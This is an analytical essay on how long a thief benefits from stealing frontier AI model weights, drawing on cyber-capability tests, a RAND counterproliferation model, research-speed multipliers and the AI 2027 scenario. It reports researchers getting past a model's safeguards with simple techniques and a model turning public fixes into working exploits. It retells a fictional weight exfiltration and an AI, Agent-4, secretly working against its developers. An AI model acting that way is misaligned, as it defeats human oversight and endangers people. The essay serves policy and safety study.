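GLM-5.3 is a better candidate. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the company then published the weights. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

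Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that malicious users now had access to models comparable to Mythos Preview. The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has some interest in describing a free rival as dangerous, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how close that rival came to its own best model at hacking.

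If Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, Mythos Preview had no downloadable equal for 4.7 months, and the thief had 3.7 months of exclusive use. AsiaOne also reports a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by about four months. That fits these figures well, since four months before GLM-5.3's release was late April, just after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

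Barry's estimate of six to seven months is harder to reconcile. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives late January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. Counting back from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, which is much closer. If the first way of counting is right, GLM-5.3 wasn't quite Mythos Preview's equal, and the next candidate was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, almost seven months after the imagined theft. The stolen copy would therefore have been exclusive for five to seven months, minus the time needed to set it up. Tests that directly compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview support the five-month figure.

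The copy would have fallen behind the best models much sooner. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved network in 3 of 10. By the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 attack scenarios set by the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 in a separate, slightly different assessment. Falling behind would have mattered to a thief competing with the United States, but not to one that wanted to rob small companies with neglected networks.

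After August, such a thief might have stopped using the stolen copy anyway, because a downloaded model can't be traced to a theft and may be cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

### RAND's model of a limited window

Governments can also try to keep dangerous models from users they don't trust. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, RAND, August 2026) models how such efforts weaken over time. In the model, each potential user weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, the cost falls and more users decide the capability is worth acquiring, including many the authorities don't trust. Monitoring and stopping them takes more and more work, which may eventually exceed what the authorities can sustain, even if no rules are relaxed.

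An example with invented numbers shows how much time controls might buy. Suppose that ten untrusted groups would pay $1 billion for a capability, that halving the price doubles the number of groups, and that the price falls fourfold a year. The number of groups after t years is

n = 10 × 4^t / k

where k is the factor by which controls raise the price. Without controls, k is 1, and there are 40 groups after one year and 160 after two. If the authorities can keep watch on 100 groups, they lose their grip after about 20 months. Controls that double the price postpone this to 26 months. Doubling the number of groups the authorities can watch buys the same six months. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI's best guess implies, each doubling buys only about three.

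Export controls on chips and rules for renting computing power are controls of this kind. Sytsma expects them to delay the spread of a capability but not to contain it permanently, and recommends two ways to make better use of the delay. One is to choose enforcement methods whose cost rises slowly as the number of people to watch increases. The other is to build safeguards around whatever else an attacker needs to turn a model's help into harm, since those inputs may stay scarce after the models have become common.

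Theft is a shortcut in this model, because a state that can mount a $10 million operation might get a billion-dollar capability on the day its developer finishes it. A company's security therefore also raises the price of acquiring the capability. Publication fits the model less well than theft does. In the example, the number of groups able to acquire a capability grows smoothly, but when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the price of acquiring its level of hacking ability fell almost overnight to the cost of running the AI.

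Nuclear weapons have been easier to contain than AI because they depend on enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls this a physical bottleneck, and points out that enforcement still took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Toner imagines what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. AI is closer to that case, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip caught up with frontier models within a year.

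### The adaptation buffer

As an alternative to permanent control, Toner proposes using an "adaptation buffer", the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) had already defined adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. AISI similarly describes the cyber gap as time for defenders to prepare.

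Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by improving tests and forecasts, which lets preparation start sooner, and by modestly delaying the publication of new capabilities, which leaves more time to prepare. Toner supports such delays but rejects a permanent effort to stop capabilities from spreading, because that effort would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

The preparation needn't involve AI. Toner's examples for hacking include training the operators of power and water systems, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological weapons, they include screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling masks. Some of these measures take years, so a five-month buffer is much more useful for fixing software than for building a vaccine industry.

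A theft shortens the defenders' buffer against the thief, but not against other attackers. Project Glasswing gave defenders access to Mythos Preview nearly five months before GLM-5.3 became downloadable, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If a thief had copied Mythos Preview on 7 April and had it running in May, defenders would have had one month to prepare for that thief's attacks. If the thief had copied it a month before the announcement, it would have been ready to attack on the day the defenders got access. The defenders probably also wouldn't have known that they needed to hurry.

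### Can defenders use the time?

Defenders gain little from a head start if they can't act on it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted more attacks on flaws that were already known but not yet fixed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment that showed how easily this could happen. GLM-5.3 received only the information that was public when each new version of the Firefox browser came out, including security fixes that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model developed a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days to develop and cost about $1,000 in computing.

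This complicates the idea of a buffer, because the attacker learned where to look from the fixes themselves. A programme that finds 10,000 flaws will also lead to many published fixes, each of which helps attackers until users install it. The danger is greatest just as weaker, freely available models become good enough to use these hints.

The $1,000 understates what an attacker would pay, since Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total, including on building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success, though they caution that a better model or better instructions might succeed. They also reported a previously unknown Firefox flaw that the recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in its 27 October release.

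Developers can respond by delivering fixes faster. They can keep a fix private until it is ready to go out, and shorten the time between testing an update and shipping it. Firefox and Chrome now both update every week, but an attacker who needs only two days could still exploit a flaw before users get the fix. These changes are relatively easy for a browser company because its users' machines mostly update automatically.

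Defenders can use downloadable models too. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, a website that hosts such models. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic of open models, calls Delangue's claim overstated and says attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument works best for organisations with security engineers to spare, which most hospitals don't have.

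Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent serious damage, and she has little confidence in it if several new threats arrive at once. But she argues that trying to block access indefinitely would do worse. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warns in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the timeline "is not years, it is months" and tells company boards to make sure their defences work during a real attack.

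Slow patching also makes a stolen model useful for longer. If a hospital takes a year to install a fix, a copy of Mythos Preview that found the flaw in May 2026 could still exploit it the following spring, long after the thief had lost exclusive use of the model.

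## Why short-timeline views treat a few months as decisive

People who hold the short-timeline view worry most that a thief will use a stolen model for AI research, even though the same model could also find flaws in a hospital's software. Their argument has four steps. First, AI will soon do much of the work of AI research. Second, a thief with such a model will speed up its own research roughly as much as the victim does. Third, when research moves that fast, being a few months ahead means having much more capable AI. Fourth, whoever is ahead can turn that lead into lasting power, or can at least slow down to make its AI safe without falling behind. If any of these steps is wrong, a few months matter much less.

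People with short timelines most fear the theft of a model that is about to automate AI research, because a country that had been well behind could then automate its own. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI from states, calls this moment the "snowball point" in *Security* and expects progress to accelerate very quickly once AI does most of the important parts of the research. Until then, a stolen model becomes outdated much like other software, but afterwards it can help build its own replacement. On this view, a stolen model's value depends mainly on whether it has crossed that threshold, and much less on how soon a rival will match it.

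### How much AI speeds up AI research

*AI 2027* defines the research multiplier as how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company gets as much research done in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. This includes the effect of everything that slows researchers down, such as waiting for experiments to finish. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better methods and the rest to more chips. The multiplier applies only to better methods, so a multiplier of 4 only roughly doubles the overall pace.

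The multiplier rises much less than programming speed does. In the scenario, the leading American company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder in March 2027, each working 30 times as fast as a person. But its research goes only four times as fast, because experiments still need chips and time, and someone still has to choose which ones to run.

Real multipliers are lower. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its products and that AI made its research significantly faster, but the company didn't yet believe the research was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions.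 Claude's choice held up against the human researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. This improvement may be more important than the share of code Claude writes, because choosing good experiments is one of the last jobs people keep in *AI 2027*.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up its work, which Kahn (2026) covers in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. In November it added that its agents had completed, unaided, about 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is fast improvement, but handing half of its short tasks to AI doesn't necessarily double a company's research speed. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But a month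 later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

A multiplier between 1 and 2 fits these reports best. That is well short of the snowball point, so the short-timeline view depends on how quickly the multiplier is rising.

In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, used the speed-up that AI gives programmers to estimate when AI could fully automate coding. The estimate assumes that the speed-up's excess over 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, guesses that programmers at leading companies work twice as fast with AI, that the excess doubles every five months, and that AI could replace all of them at a speed-up of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts full automation of coding in the spring of 2028.

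Estimates of how soon coding will be fully automated depend heavily on how much AI speeds up the work now. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest that AI made them four times as fast by April 2026, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Starting from a fourfold speed-up, coding would be fully automated in 13 months. But employees probably overestimate the benefit, and the two surveys covered different groups. A study by METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, full automation would take 44 months. Progress could also stall if AI became much better at writing code without becoming more trustworthy, since people would still have to check the code.

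### What the thief's chips allow

The short-timeline argument depends on the thief gaining the victim's research multiplier along with the weights. *AI 2027* assumes the thief would gain most of it. Early in the story, an American model called Agent-1 gives its developer a multiplier of 1.5, and stealing it could speed up China's research by nearly 50%.

Having fewer chips makes this harder. By June 2027 in the scenario, the American company uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its best model, and 25% for experiments. A thief with a fifth of the company's computing power could run as many copies on 30% of its chips, but running as many experiments would take 125%. The thief would therefore have as many AI researchers, but they would wait much longer for results.

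Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter controls on chip exports to China, uses the same reasoning. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods than its competitors. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from the controls, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its motives.

The stolen model can make up for part of China's chip shortage. In *AI 2027*, China has many different kinds of chips, which are hard to use together efficiently. Engineers can fix most of this with enough effort and testing, and the stolen model does the work in about a month. China then gets nearly as much out of each chip as the Americans do, though it still has fewer of them.

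Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. Greenblatt expects China to steal the models that first make AI researchers' labour ten times as productive, and probably also the first models that can replace top human experts. Security would be good enough only for the far more capable models that follow. If so, the two countries would have about the same models, and their progress would depend on their computing power, how quickly China adapted the stolen models, and how well each country used them. Greenblatt thinks computing power would matter most, because AI could help with the other two. Export controls would therefore have to cover chips for running models as well as chips for training them.

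### A gain that grows while the model ages

An example with invented numbers shows how a theft could be worth more after four months than on the day it happened. An ordinary month of progress is what the leader would achieve in a month without AI help. The thief starts six ordinary months behind and has a fifth of the leader's computing power. If research speed is proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.4, doubling computing power makes research 32% faster. With the same AI help as the leader, the thief then works at 0.2^0.4, or about 0.53, of the leader's speed.

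The leader's multiplier is 3. The thief's is also 3 if it steals the model, and 1.2 if it doesn't. In four months:

- the leader makes 3 × 4 = 12 ordinary months of progress;
- the thief makes 0.53 × 3 × 4 = 6.3 with the stolen model;
- the thief makes 0.53 × 1.2 × 4 = 2.5 without it.

With the stolen model, the thief starts level with the leader and ends up 12 − 6.3 = 5.7 months behind. Without it, the thief ends up 6 + 12 − 2.5 = 15.5 months behind. The thief's gain from the theft therefore grows from six months on the first day to 9.8 months by the end. By then the leader is a year of ordinary progress ahead of the stolen model, but the thief has used the copy to do research it couldn't otherwise have done.

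More generally, the gain after t months is

G = 6 + s(m₁ − m₀)t

where s is the thief's relative speed, here 0.53, m₁ is its multiplier with the stolen model and m₀ is its multiplier without it.

The 0.4 is an assumption. If research speed were proportional to computing power, the gain after four months would be 7.4 months instead of 9.8. If the thief spent the first month getting the model to run, the gain would be 8.8 months. If better methods account for only half of AI progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, the gain in overall capability would be 7.9 months. The gain still grows in each case, but more slowly.

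Under this formula, the gain shrinks only if the thief's research goes more slowly with the stolen model than it would have without it. If the thief kept using a stolen model with a multiplier of 1.5 when it could have built or downloaded one with a multiplier of 2, it would lose about a quarter of an ordinary month every month. A sensible thief would switch models, but East Germany's espionage tended to displace its own research.

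The assumption that the thief starts level with the leader is more doubtful, because copying only the weights doesn't teach the thief how to build the next model. The thief's engineers might have to start with their own models, six months behind, and use the stolen copy to help improve them. In that case, the copy is the thief's best model until the thief's own models overtake it. The table compares the gain after four months under both assumptions.

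| Multiplier with the stolen model | Multiplier without it | Gain if the thief can build on the model | Gain if its own models must catch up first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 6.6 months | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 3 | 1.2 | 9.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 10 | 1.2 | 24.5 months | 18.5 months |

With multipliers of 3 and 1.2, the gain for a thief that has to catch up falls to 3.6 months before the thief's own models overtake the stolen copy. The gain then grows again and passes six months a little over six months after the theft. With a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 3, the gain falls to about one month and takes years to recover. The stolen model would need a multiplier of about 4 for the gain to have grown at all within four months.

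That is one way to quantify the threshold. If Anthropic is right that its research doesn't yet go twice as fast, the gain to a thief that took only the weights of a 2026 model would shrink for many months. A thief that also took the code and methods might be able to build on the model straight away, and then even a small multiplier would help. This assumes the multipliers are fixed, but in practice they would rise as each side built better models.

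### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

When AI is speeding up research, a constant lead in months means a growing lead in capability. In *AI 2027*, the leader's research-speed multiplier rises from 4 in March 2027 to 50 in September, doubling about every seven weeks. A follower two months behind on the same path would have about 43% of the leader's multiplier. The scenario's August figures are close to that, at 10 for China and 25 for the American company. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's supplement on espionage, explains that such a lead can compound because the side with better AI also improves its AI faster.

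Research could also run out of easy discoveries. *AI 2027* gives an example in which ordinary research halves the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers reached the limits of what better methods can do. The leader would reach those limits in 18 to 37 days, and a follower two months behind with the same multiplier would reach them two months later. The leader would have an enormous advantage for those two months, but once the follower caught up on methods, the side with more chips would be ahead. A short lead could therefore be decisive only if the leader used it to do something irreversible.

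The explosion could also be slower. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model now allows for the training runs that developers need before they can benefit from new methods, which makes very fast growth less likely. One of its forecasters gives a 25% chance that hidden delays would make the step from automated coding to AI as good as top human experts take at least six months. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything within about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end it would take about five years, and a six-month lead would matter much less.

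### The theft of Agent-2

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, China's leading AI company, DeepCent, is about six months behind its American rival, OpenBrain, in mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its government is merging the country's AI companies around DeepCent. In January 2027, OpenBrain is finishing Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of its research. OpenBrain doesn't release the model publicly but shows it to the US government in February. China's leaders then order their spies to steal it.

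An employee with administrator access, who may not know about the plot, lets the thieves into about 25 servers. They get the keys that protect the model as the servers load it. Each server then sends out about 4% of the file, slowly enough to avoid a noticeable jump in traffic, and the theft takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors the network detects an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but by then China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do little immediate damage.

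DeepCent starts with the same model as OpenBrain but quickly falls behind again. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to build Agent-3 by March. By August, DeepCent is two months behind, down from six before the theft. It probably gained more than those four months, because its weaker models were already causing it to lose ground and the gap would have kept growing without Agent-2.

In *AI 2027*, China steals only one model because a second theft would take too long. After the first, OpenBrain shuts down many of its data centres' fast internet connections. Agent-3 is about ten terabytes, and the scenario estimates that getting that much data out would take more than three months. China is only two months behind, so it would gain nothing by waiting that long for a copy. American intelligence agencies are also confident that they would see a larger operation coming. A co-author later said that the choice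 between one theft and several had been a toss-up, but that China was too close behind by then for another to be worthwhile.

Greenblatt, who commented on the scenario before publication, still considers a single theft plausible but now thinks China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, or at least what their later training had added. Developers have been moving towards smaller models that owe more of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from what succeeds. Thieves may also be able to shrink a model before sending it out, such as by distilling it. At a rate that moves ten terabytes in 90 days, one terabyte takes nine days. Limits on outgoing data would then delay a theft from OpenBrain by days instead of months, and if China kept its access, it could steal newer models too.

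Defenders would also need time to improve their security. Dean estimates that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to go from protecting against criminals to protecting against the most capable states. By then, the AI in the scenario has gone from automating coding to surpassing humans at everything.

### How the scenario compares with 2026

The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 review found that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. The predictions that AI would automate a lot of coding in early 2026 and that China would lag by six months both held up well, with the review estimating the lag at about seven months. The review also kept the estimate that China had 12% of the world's computing power, although Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for the end of 2025 suggests that this is too high.

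The most important miss is that China's government, as far as the reviewers could tell, hadn't merged the country's AI companies or moved their chips to one site. A stolen model would therefore do less for China's research than Agent-2 does in the story, at least until the government had gathered enough chips to run it. But a theft might be easier. In the scenario, OpenBrain has reached the third of RAND's five security levels by this point. The reviewers doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic have, because neither company is secure against today's AI agents.

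Research multipliers are also close to the scenario's. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 2 by the beginning of 2027, just before Agent-2. Anthropic said in August that its research was significantly faster but not twice as fast, which would fit between the two. The AI Futures Project considers the match less close because it has lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

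Its forecasts have moved in both directions since publication:

- In April 2025, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AI that can do everything a human can, but their median forecasts were later. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could do all of a top engineer's coding was 2030.
- In July 2025, changes to the forecasting model pushed its median date for that milestone back by a year and a half.
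- In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
- In mid-2026, the group's forecasts became slightly earlier again. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the same milestone would arrive in mid-2027.

These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, without governments slowing it down. Even so, one forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI won't reach the milestone until after January 2035. If it takes that long, a model stolen in 2026 will be obsolete long before any snowball point.

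### Would the lead bring lasting power?

Officials in *AI 2027* worry that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattacks. Anthropic warns that a government with the most capable model could deploy new military capabilities within weeks. Even a brief lead might be decisive if the leader could disable its rival's weapons and communications before the rival caught up.

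Nuclear deterrence is a serious obstacle to this, because China can threaten nuclear retaliation without having the best AI. To gain lasting power over China, the United States would have to find and disable nearly all of its nuclear weapons at once, or be able to stop them in flight. Officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether AI could undermine deterrence, but they never find out. The United States would also have to trust its new AI with an attack it could attempt only once, and it would still have to build any equipment the AI designed.

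The story's endings don't support the idea that a short lead brings victory over a rival state, either. In both endings, which Lifland describes in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), the United States and China make a deal. In one, each country's AI secretly has its own goals, and the AIs later kill nearly everyone. In the other, only the American AI is trustworthy. Even *2028*, which warns about falling behind, expects a continuing contest with no finish line.

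Deterrence might also fail if a country that expected to lose attacked the leader's data centres. Thiergart argues that the temptation to attack would grow steeply around the snowball point, when a company that lost its computers might never catch up. Nobody knows whether recovery would take days, weeks or months. Hidden sabotage could do similar harm by slowly spoiling the leader's work. Stolen methods would make sabotage easier, because the attacker would know more about its target.

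Sabotage could cancel the benefit of a theft, since a thief that gained four months would lose them if retaliation stopped its work for as long. In *AI 2027*, the first American cyberattacks fail, but the Pentagon later draws up plans to bomb Chinese data centres, and some Chinese officials want to act against Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips. *AI 2027* assumes that sabotage by the two sides would roughly cancel out, but treats it as uncertain whether attack or defence would be easier. If attack is easier, both countries would progress more slowly, and a stolen model would benefit the thief less.

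### The lead as time for safety work

The more convincing reason to treat a few months as decisive is that the leader may need them to make its AI safe. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers find signs in September 2027 that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. They want to stop using it until they understand why. Other staff reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead. In the ending that *AI 2027* treats as more likely, the company keeps using Agent-4.

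According to AXRP's interview, the theft leaves OpenBrain little time. Even in the hopeful ending, the company has only a few months to switch to a safer kind of model, and can't be sure that the change has worked. Lifland and colleagues tried for a while to write an ending in which humanity would survive even if safety took much longer, but they couldn't find a realistic way for the United States and China to reach it.

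The invented example above shows how a theft could take so much time from the leader. Suppose that after four months the leader stops all its research and the thief carries on at the same speed. With the stolen model, the thief is 5.7 ordinary months behind and makes about 1.6 ordinary months of progress each month, so it catches up in 3.6 months. Without the stolen model, it is 15.5 ordinary months behind and makes 0.63 each month, so it needs about two years. Two years is probably an overestimate, since the thief's own AI would improve in the meantime, but the theft still takes away most of the time the leader could have spent on safety. The leader would also be uncertain how far behind the thief was, and if it thought the gap might be only one month, it might not dare to pause at all.

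The lost time matters only if the leader would have used it. Some evidence suggests it would. Kahn reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Anthropic is especially unsure whether developers could control an AI that was improving itself at a speed limited only by computing power. A race would make such a pause harder. Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies would skip prudent safety tests and governments would hesitate over new rules. It wants the United States to establish a lead of 12 to 24 months.

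A larger lead could also make the leader less careful. A company that felt safe from competition might use the extra months to build more powerful AI. Theft might even calm a race if the stolen model can't do much research, because a country that had its rival's model would know what the rival could do and wouldn't have to prepare for something worse. But once a model can automate research, a rival with a copy can also use it to build something better in secret, so each side has a stronger reason to hurry.

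American rivals also limit the leader's time. In *AI 2027*, other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. The real leaders are closer together, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models only two points apart on Epoch AI's index in mid-September 2026. Neither company could pause for long without losing its place to the other, whether or not China had stolen anything. A law could make both slow down together, but it wouldn't bind a Chinese laboratory running a stolen copy. The theft would therefore take away the most time if American companies had already agreed to slow down.

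## Why gradualist views treat the gain as brief

A leader should worry about losing a few months only if something in those months could settle who stays ahead, and gradualists doubt that anything will. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but expect its benefits to arrive over decades, as people slowly change how they work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If they are right, other countries will have matched a stolen model long before most companies in the country that stole it have learned to use it.

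### No single moment of victory

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work, with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb worked, and its use helped end a war quickly. They expect AGI to differ on both counts. Experts already disagreed about whether OpenAI's o3 qualified, and a model that did qualify would change little until people had built products around it and learned to use them.

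Gradualists distinguish a model's capability, which is how well it solves tasks, from its power, which is how much it can change the world. Power depends on what people connect the model to and allow it to do, so a country that steals a very capable model doesn't immediately become more powerful.

Leads in AI have also been short. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hundreds of thousands of people work on the technology, mostly in private companies, and that this is too many people to keep secrets. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that Google was far ahead in 2017 and OpenAI seemed far ahead a few years later, but the three leading companies now swap places every few months. He suspects that poached staff, rumours or reverse engineering have erased each lead. If so, better security would make leads last longer, so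 how short they have been is weak evidence that theft does little harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will soon improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes a huge one. They argue that AI research has several bottlenecks, including computing power, data that developers can collect only in the real world, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. Even if methods improved without limit, they expect that people would take years to put them to use. They admit they could be wrong about self-improvement and want early warning of it.

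Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expresses similar doubts in a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They disagree most about whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil also sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

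In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, an earlier Epoch AI conversation, Erdil argued that AI would take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. That is longer than Erdil's later forecast, but the two concern different milestones, so Erdil's view may have changed less than the dates suggest.

Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely can still have good reason to guard weights mainly because of it. Suppose a theft does the victim one unit of harm if AI develops gradually and V units if there is an explosion. At Erdil's odds of 20%, the explosion accounts for most of the expected harm whenever 0.2 × V is more than 0.8 × 1, that is, whenever V is above 4. At 10%, V would have to be above 9.

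Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They argue that nobody has a set of similar past events, or a precise enough model, to support such probabilities, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view is right. Reasonable protection for weights seems to be one such policy.

### Power through adoption

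Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individual people and firms adopt the products, and use of the products spreads through society. The last stage may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Faster invention does little to shorten the later stages.

Gradualists' main example is electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station nearly 40 years before electric power made much difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy, which meant hiring and training them differently, and they worked out most of these changes by experiment.

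AI has some of the same problems. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A year later, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in a reply to critics that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users had been choosing its reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released the first one. These figures are old, and some barriers can fall quickly. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically.

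Barriers are harder to remove where mistakes can do serious harm. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, where losing did no harm. Self-driving cars have also learned from experience, but they took more than two decades because their developers had to limit crashes.

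In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by working inside real organisations. Ajeya Cotra, who takes the other side, asks whether AI could instead learn the necessary skills where data is easy to collect and apply them elsewhere. If it can, a thief's companies could adopt a stolen model much faster than factories adopted electricity.

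Countries also differ in how well they spread new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that a country's economic gain from a general-purpose technology depends far more on how well its companies and government use it than on whether they invented it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor put China's AI companies at most 6 to 12 months behind America's, but judged that China was well behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. A stolen model would help China's AI companies catch up, but China would still have to spend years improving in those three areas.

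The argument that slow adoption limits a stolen model's value is much weaker for military and intelligence work than for the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out. An army needs time to buy equipment and train soldiers, but a hacking unit doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention that an attacker can cause harm without slow organisational change.

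### Five months in a three-year spread

Suppose a new capability, such as handling an insurance claim from start to finish, takes three years to spread through an industry. One country gets it five months before its rival. Assume that the share of firms using it rises in a straight line from zero to 100%, and that the benefit at any moment is proportional to that share. After five months, 5/36 of the country's firms, or 14%, are using it. The share of the three-year benefit that the country has received by then is

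(5/36)² = 1.9%

Real adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then slows down again. If it follows a logistic curve, which has this shape, and rises from 5% to 95% over the three years, 2.1% of the benefit comes before the rival has matched the capability. In both cases, about 98% comes afterwards.

This makes the head start look less valuable than it is. The rival's firms begin adopting in month five, so they stay five months behind for the whole three years. On the straight-line assumption, they receive (31/36)², or 74%, of the first country's benefit over that period, so the head start is worth the remaining 26%. The advantage stops growing once both countries have fully adopted the capability, and over ten years it comes to about 5% of the first country's benefit. If the rival follows the same curve five months later, the total advantage equals five months of full use, whatever the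 curve's shape.

The table gives results for other adoption speeds, using the straight-line assumption. Both benefit columns cover the period when the capability is spreading.

| Time to spread through the industry | Firms using it after five months | Benefit received in the first five months | Benefit lost by starting five months later |
|---|---|---|---|
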